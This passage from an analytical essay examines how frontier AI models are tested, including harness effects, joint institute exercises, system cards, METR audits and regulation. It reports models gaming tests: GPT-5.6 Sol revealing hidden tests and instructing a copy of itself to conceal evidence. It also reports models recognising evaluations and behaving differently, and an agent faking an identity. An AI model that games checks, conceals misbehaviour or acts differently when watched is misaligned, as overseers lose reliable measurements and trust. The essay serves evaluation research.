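The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different reasoning settings. At matching settings, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press coverage, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%.

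Both columns describe one trained model, so the gap between them shows that Astra's performance depends on conditions. It doesn't show that Astra's pipeline is underspecified. To test for that, OpenAI would have to train Astra several times and check whether versions that scored similarly with one harness scored differently with the other.

The harness corresponds to the retinal camera. A hospital's camera matters because its doctors will use it, but many of Astra's customers may use OpenAI's features, in which case the developer's harness would be the realistic one to test with. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. To predict performance in use, an evaluator has to find out which software the users will have.

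OpenAI had already reported the effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, so ARC Prize's test of the later model is better evidence that such settings affect scores.

### When several institutes ran the same tests

NAAIMES, the network behind the evaluation guide, began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its joint exercises resemble a study run at several hospitals, since people in different countries test the same model. The models tested are now old, so the exercises are more useful as evidence about testing than about those models.

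Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than five points. The teams compared code and logs and traced the difference to faults in their testing setup, namely the way their software extracted the final answer and limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%.

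On a reading test, Singapore and the UK gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 and 73.3. The US institute asked it to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. No bug could explain these differences. All three scores are valid, but they reflect different ways of using the model. The NAAIMES guide therefore recommends that everyone use the same scoring rules, but lets evaluators adapt their prompts if they want to know what a model can do at its best.

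The second exercise, which UK AISI dates to February 2025, covered safety in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled requests involving privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override their instructions. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests, and institutes marked the answers in the languages they knew.

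On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, though some languages did better than English on privacy. An AI judge also graded the answers and disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common reason was that the judge accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Vij and colleagues estimate that every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of English, so the judge's disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than the safety gap the exercise was meant to measure.

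The meaning of some prompts depended on the country. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, and in Canada the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016. A prompt written to check whether a model would help infringe that copyright therefore tested nothing, even though it had been translated faithfully.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents, or models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one part, two agents were each given 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. Together they passed about 40% in English and roughly 35% overall. The exercise can't show that English was safer, because with 156 tasks, one agent's pass rate in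 one language has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

A failed task didn't always mean dangerous behaviour either. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it, and in English about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks failed during execution. Two AI judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. People also disagreed with each other, and some tasks had no settled answer, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

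In the other part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on cybersecurity puzzles under varying conditions. Changing the instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process made almost no difference, even though one model had hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder set. Raising the sampling temperature reduced one model's success rate but did not affect the other's. Because a condition that greatly changes one result may not change another, evaluators have to measure its effect each time.

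These exercises involved independent people and some unfamiliar conditions, but much of the material came from public tests. The institutes were also less independent of each other than separate hospitals are, because the exercises were centrally organised. An undetected error in Singapore's setup for the second exercise, for example, could have affected all ten languages.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

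The interval for the next hospital's AUC relied on the tested hospitals being like a random sample of future ones. The maker of an eye-screening model could draw such a sample, because the model has one intended use and the maker could list the clinics that might buy it. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. An evaluator can average the model's results over 20 languages or 20 kinds of task, but has no sound basis for an interval for its result on the 21st.

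The developer's records of past conversations are the closest thing to a list of outside sites. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed removing the last reply from a past conversation and having a new model write another, which tests the model on real requests. However, the developer still chooses and marks the conversations, and the test covers only what earlier users wanted.

Deciding which answers are correct is also difficult. A later examination may settle a disagreement between two doctors about a retina, but no later event will show whether the agent should have removed the patient's name before writing to the doctor. Evaluators can agree on a rule beforehand, as Seah and colleagues recommend, and then measure how well the model follows it, but a country with different privacy laws might want a different rule.

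### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model receives enough context that it may detect when a situation is invented, whereas a retinopathy model can't distinguish a clinic's photograph from a test laboratory's. If the language model then behaves differently, testing at more sites won't help unless some of them look like real use.

Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of real tasks of some kind but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises three-quarters of the test scenarios. The measured rate will be 0.5%. More scenarios from the same source wouldn't correct this underestimate, just as they wouldn't correct a judge's consistent bias.

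In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models to tell them apart. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Within each of the three companies' families of closed models, the newest model did best.

Those figures describe what models can do when asked. The researchers did not study whether models notice the difference without being asked, or whether they act on it. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. Writing style also affected the results. All the models in one comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing the last few messages of a conversation did not remove this effect, which complicates the proposal to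 reuse real conversations as tests.

Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models tested, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information changes the model's behaviour.

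Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaves differently when it suspects a test, in work that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, while most other results changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may be less safe in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may help it spot misuse, in which case real misuse would also trigger that suspicion. Measuring the same signals during real attempts at misuse would help decide between these explanations.

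Developers more often count how many times a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests with the rate in real traffic, and finds the two consistent except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The comparison is sensible because the raw count would be misleading if the model also sometimes suspected a test during ordinary use. But the report warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it hasn't noticed one. Anthropic says that its Mythos 5 model has significant awareness of being evaluated and doesn't always put it into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, says that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested it was considering whether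 it was in a test.

Recognising a test may also make a model look less safe. In the third joint exercise, an agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, describing the task as a simulation and warning about responsible use. It might have refused if the application had looked real. Evaluators therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that a model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

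### Is monitoring the better counterpart?

The medical analogy works best once someone has given the model a specific job. A tax office that uses a model to answer letters has a single purpose for it, staff who can judge most of the replies, and a list of branches to sample from. It can hold back several branches as outside sites, as a hospital group could. Singapore's institute has published advice on this kind of testing, which covers the whole product rather than the model alone and starts by identifying the relevant risks and building a realistic setting. For the underlying model, the analogy is still useful as a guide to what to ask about any test: whether the developer could have seen the data, who chose the conditions, and who gains from a pass.

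Monitoring after release is arguably the true counterpart to outside-site testing, because only real use includes the tasks nobody thought to test. It also needs no invented scenarios, which a model could recognize as tests. The FDA's paper on generative devices considers relying on monitoring in a similar way. However, the developer usually holds the records, so monitoring isn't independent unless outsiders can examine them.

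Monitoring is more like the recurring local checks that Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to make than like a test at an outside site. It can begin only after release, but a developer needs evidence before deciding whether to release a model. As with medical chatbots, the case for relying on monitoring weakens as errors become more harmful, because a developer can't undo a cyberattack the way it can correct a clumsy translation.

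## What do audits of frontier models report, and what do the rules require?

When developers release a frontier model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that describes their own tests and summarises tests by outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's conduct as an agent.

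Anthropic's most comprehensive test of Claude Opus 5.5's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, is an automated behavioural audit. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model got the best scores of any model so far. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) says the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios and the model beat other recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

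Outside testers also publish their own reports. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). The table compares some of what Anthropic, METR and UK AISI reported about three models.

| Model and tester | Amount of testing | Statistical uncertainty | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | About 2,000 scenarios in the behavioural audit | A margin of error for at least one result, on elections | The released model and a "helpful-only" variant with less safety training |
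| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | More than 100 coding tasks | 95% intervals for two of three estimates | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
| Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI | Ten attempts per checkpoint at each simulated attack | Ranges from worst to best attempt, and error bands for the length of task it can complete | Two checkpoints |

None of the extra versions comes from repeating training with a new seed. A helpful-only variant shows what a model could do if its refusals failed, and a later checkpoint shows the effect of further development. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, sampling 1,000 transcripts across the final model, two partly trained snapshots and another variant, according to thezvi. METR's post on Sol includes neither results from repeated training nor the number of attempts the model had at each task.

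The Opus 5.5 card shows why repeated training runs would be useful. Compared with Claude Opus 5, the new model did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It scored slightly lower on elections, though within the margin of error, and was slightly more even-handed on political requests. Small changes in both directions could also appear if Anthropic had changed only the seed. Two seeds of the small Qwen model described earlier differed by up to 0.08 in how often they refused harmless requests. A margin of error that covers only the questions and answers can't show which changes in Opus 5.5 came from better or worse training methods and which came from chance in a single run.

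Other errors have nothing to do with chance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. In the system card's change log, OpenAI (2026) says that on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model on those tests has to use the added results, because the old versions measure something slightly different. Error bars on the original scores would not have revealed either problem.

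### What outsiders tested, and on what terms

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. METR had ten business days of access through an API, which let it send tasks to the model on Anthropic's servers. Its five tasks included a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a task that used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

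Independent testers ran this test, but unlike an outside hospital's photographs, the material was not all new to the model. The speedrun is a public contest, so the model's training data may have included the winning methods.

METR did not assess the model's alignment, so its test does not check the findings of the behavioural audit. It also did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. Anthropic names Frontier Design as another outside tester. A model can therefore be described as "independently tested before release" even if outsiders tested only some of the developer's claims.

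METR did this work unpaid. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone as a result. But OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had worked under the same terms on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

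A company's right to approve reports before publication matters even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reports that were published, as with outside-site tests in medicine.

Government institutes are more independent, though their conclusions can still rest on small numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes cyber tests by UK AISI. The blog post *Claude Opus 5* quotes the institute's judgement that Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once they have access. The blogger doubts that Opus 5 is comparable to the other two, partly because it turned far fewer of the flaws it found into working attacks.

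It takes more attempts to show that two models are alike than to show that they differ greatly. If two models each complete an attack in 5 of 10 attempts, the 95% interval for the difference between their true success rates runs from about −37 to +37 percentage points. The equal scores are therefore compatible with one model's true success rate being twice the other's.

### Eleven hours or 270

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a scoring decision mattered more than statistical error. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success and takes the horizon as the point where the curve crosses 50%.

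Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
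|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the interval under the usual rule is eight times the lower end. Switching from failures to successes multiplies the estimate by at least 24. For comparison, METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five.

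How testers score cheating can greatly change the measured horizon. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, solving six properly, failing six and cheating on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the testers discard those attempts. Since the horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, it is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the second. Collecting 200 attempts instead of 20 would narrow the interval around each figure but would not shrink the 40-point gap between the first two.

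Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several informative long tasks. With so little data on long tasks, the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere, so the upper limit reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It also meant assuming that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on others of the same length, but a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have done worse.

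The right way to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting it as failure measures how much honest work the model will do, and is a reasonable default. The score may still understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have managed the task without it. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how well the model can pass by any means, which is weak evidence of its software engineering ability.

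METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. Transformer notes that under the usual rule Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure and its interval would not have known that the ranking depended on how METR treated cheating.

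METR also thinks that its harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The training run may matter too. If another run of Sol's pipeline had produced a model that cheated half as often, that model's measured horizon could have been quite different even if it were no better at programming.

### Arguments from earlier models

Developers also rely on evidence other than tests of the finished model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It bases this on experience with earlier Anthropic models and with adversarially designed training, an assessment of the processes used to train the current models, and Anthropic's alignment tests.

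Only the alignment tests examine the current models directly. The other arguments are about what Anthropic's way of training tends to produce, so how much results vary between training runs is relevant to them. One supporting claim is that the specific training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown misalignment of this kind. Anthropic could partly check that claim by repeating those processes on smaller models, or by repeating the later stages on a large one.

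Experience with earlier models is useful but limited evidence. A training pipeline that goes wrong one time in four could still produce ten models without problems, and each new frontier model comes from a somewhat different pipeline. The risk report lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Such a change would make earlier models a poor guide.

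Anthropic reasoned the same way in the Opus 5 card. It had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. This resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices, but the argument is stronger than similarity alone because Anthropic also tested Opus 5. It is again weak for any behaviour that neither model's tests covered.

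The conclusions are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", and Opus 5.5 is also rated "low". These ratings have no error bars, so an outsider has to read the argument to judge how much changed. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. It reviewed two versions of the report and explained how its reviews differed. Such a review can find gaps in an argument without running the model.

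### What the European code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to setting standards for these tests. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that pose systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can show they comply with the AI Act by following the code, while others have to show it some other way.

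The code's appendix on model evaluations calls for rigorous tests with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is correct for the conditions of the test. Sol's cheating and OpenAI's misconfigured health test both threaten internal validity. External validity means that the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, so a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test undermines it.

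Reproducibility means that other people could repeat the evaluation with the same data, computer code and conditions and get consistent results. Like the FDA's definition, it applies to the measurement, not to training. The code does not require developers to train a model more than once.

The code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the model alongside the developer's own teams. It makes exceptions for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, and for a company that has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The exception for similar models is sensible for minor updates, but it brings back the problem of comparing a new model with an old one, because the developer has to know that the new model is at least similarly safe before outsiders have tested it.

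Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could reasonably use its information requests to ask how many candidate models a developer trained and how it chose the one it released. It could not find this out through its own tests, which can cover only models that the developer has kept.

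### American rules

NIST's draft advice on automated benchmarks is voluntary, but it is more specific about statistics than the European code and calls for confidence intervals or standard errors. Following it would improve many published results, though an interval for one model does not include the variation between training runs.

The states have focused on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. The summary must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that their role was small. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure requirements.

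Illinois goes further and will require annual audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own procedures, a company whose procedures never mention error bars or repeated runs could pass every year. Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. Anthropic, for example, published system cards for new models in July and twice in September 2026.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, so its value will depend on whether the companies let the auditor see their evidence and publish its findings.

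### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR had already given a good reason for closer access in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which reassured METR because a company that catches such conduct would probably also notice more serious misalignment. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide it. An outsider who briefly tests a finished model before release can't tell whether its behaviour has improved or it is hiding misbehaviour. That would take deep access to the company's internal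 systems.

METR's reassurance deserves some caution, because catching obvious misconduct doesn't show that monitoring would catch subtler misconduct. The incidents OpenAI shared also included some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. But the point about access is sound, and it applies to training runs as well. Someone inside the company could find out how many runs failed, whether the developer used the behavioural audit to choose between candidates, and how differently those candidates behaved, none of which is visible through an API.

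Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after Amodei's essay. METR had ten days of API access to the model for a conventional outside test, not an embedded one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also includes a METR report on that model's capabilities. Outside testing has therefore continued, but these tests alone don't fulfil the promise. Embedded evaluators would need access to training records and the right to publish unwelcome findings. Without that right, they might be able to tell the public less than METR did about Sol, even though they would know more.

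### Should developers report spread across fine-tuning runs?

Repeating a full training run for an audit is too much to expect of a frontier developer. A more modest proposal is for the developer to repeat the last stages of training, perhaps five times, from the same pretrained model, run the same behavioural audit on every version and report all the results.

Repeated fine-tuning would be most useful for comparing one generation of models with the next. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 4.0% of 2,000 unrelated scenarios and a new one in 2.5%. The standard error of the difference is 0.56 percentage points, so the new model is clearly better on scenarios of this kind (p = 0.007). Now suppose the rate also varies between fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points beyond sampling error. The standard error for comparing the two training methods is then 0.90 points, and the same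 difference is no longer convincing evidence that the new method is better (p = 0.10).

Users can still be glad of the new model, because it did better. But the developer has weaker grounds for believing that its new method caused the improvement or that the next model will keep it. This distinction matters in practice because Anthropic uses earlier models in its risk report.

The extra computing is a serious objection to repeated training runs. If the repeated stages take 2% of the computing needed for the whole model, four extra runs add 8%, but if they take 30%, the extra runs more than double the total. A developer with a long reinforcement-learning stage could repeat a shortened version or use a smaller model, though the results would be a rougher guide to the model it releases.

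Secrecy is a weaker objection, because a company could publish a table of misbehaviour rates for five anonymous versions and reveal very little about its methods or budget. It could share details of the runs that might reveal more with a regulator or an outside reviewer in confidence, as Anthropic did with the unredacted sabotage report it gave METR.

Outside evaluators have too little time to test versions other than the one people will use. If METR had divided its ten days between five versions of Opus 5.5, it would have had two days for each and learned less about the version being deployed. The developer controls the training and has an automated audit, so it can measure how much results vary between versions itself and leave outsiders to test the shipped model.

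The greater danger is that people will read too much into the result. A developer could publish a narrow spread as proof of safety, even though all five versions might share a fault from pretraining. Five runs are also too few for a precise estimate. A measured standard deviation of 0.5 points could reflect a true value anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4, and if none of the five versions showed a particular failure, that would rule out only failure rates above 45%.

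These limits are a reason not to make a narrow spread a condition of release, since a developer might then prefer a method that fails consistently. Developers could still publish the results and state which stages varied. The case for publishing is strongest for behaviours that a company's safety argument depends on, such as a model deceiving users or acting outside its instructions, and for training changes the company presents as improvements. It is weak when a single success is enough to show that a model has a capability.

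Developers often train several candidate models before choosing one. As a first step, they could report how many they trained, how they chose and whether the audit influenced the choice, which would require no extra training. If the audit did influence the choice, the published score needs to be confirmed on scenarios that played no part in the decision.
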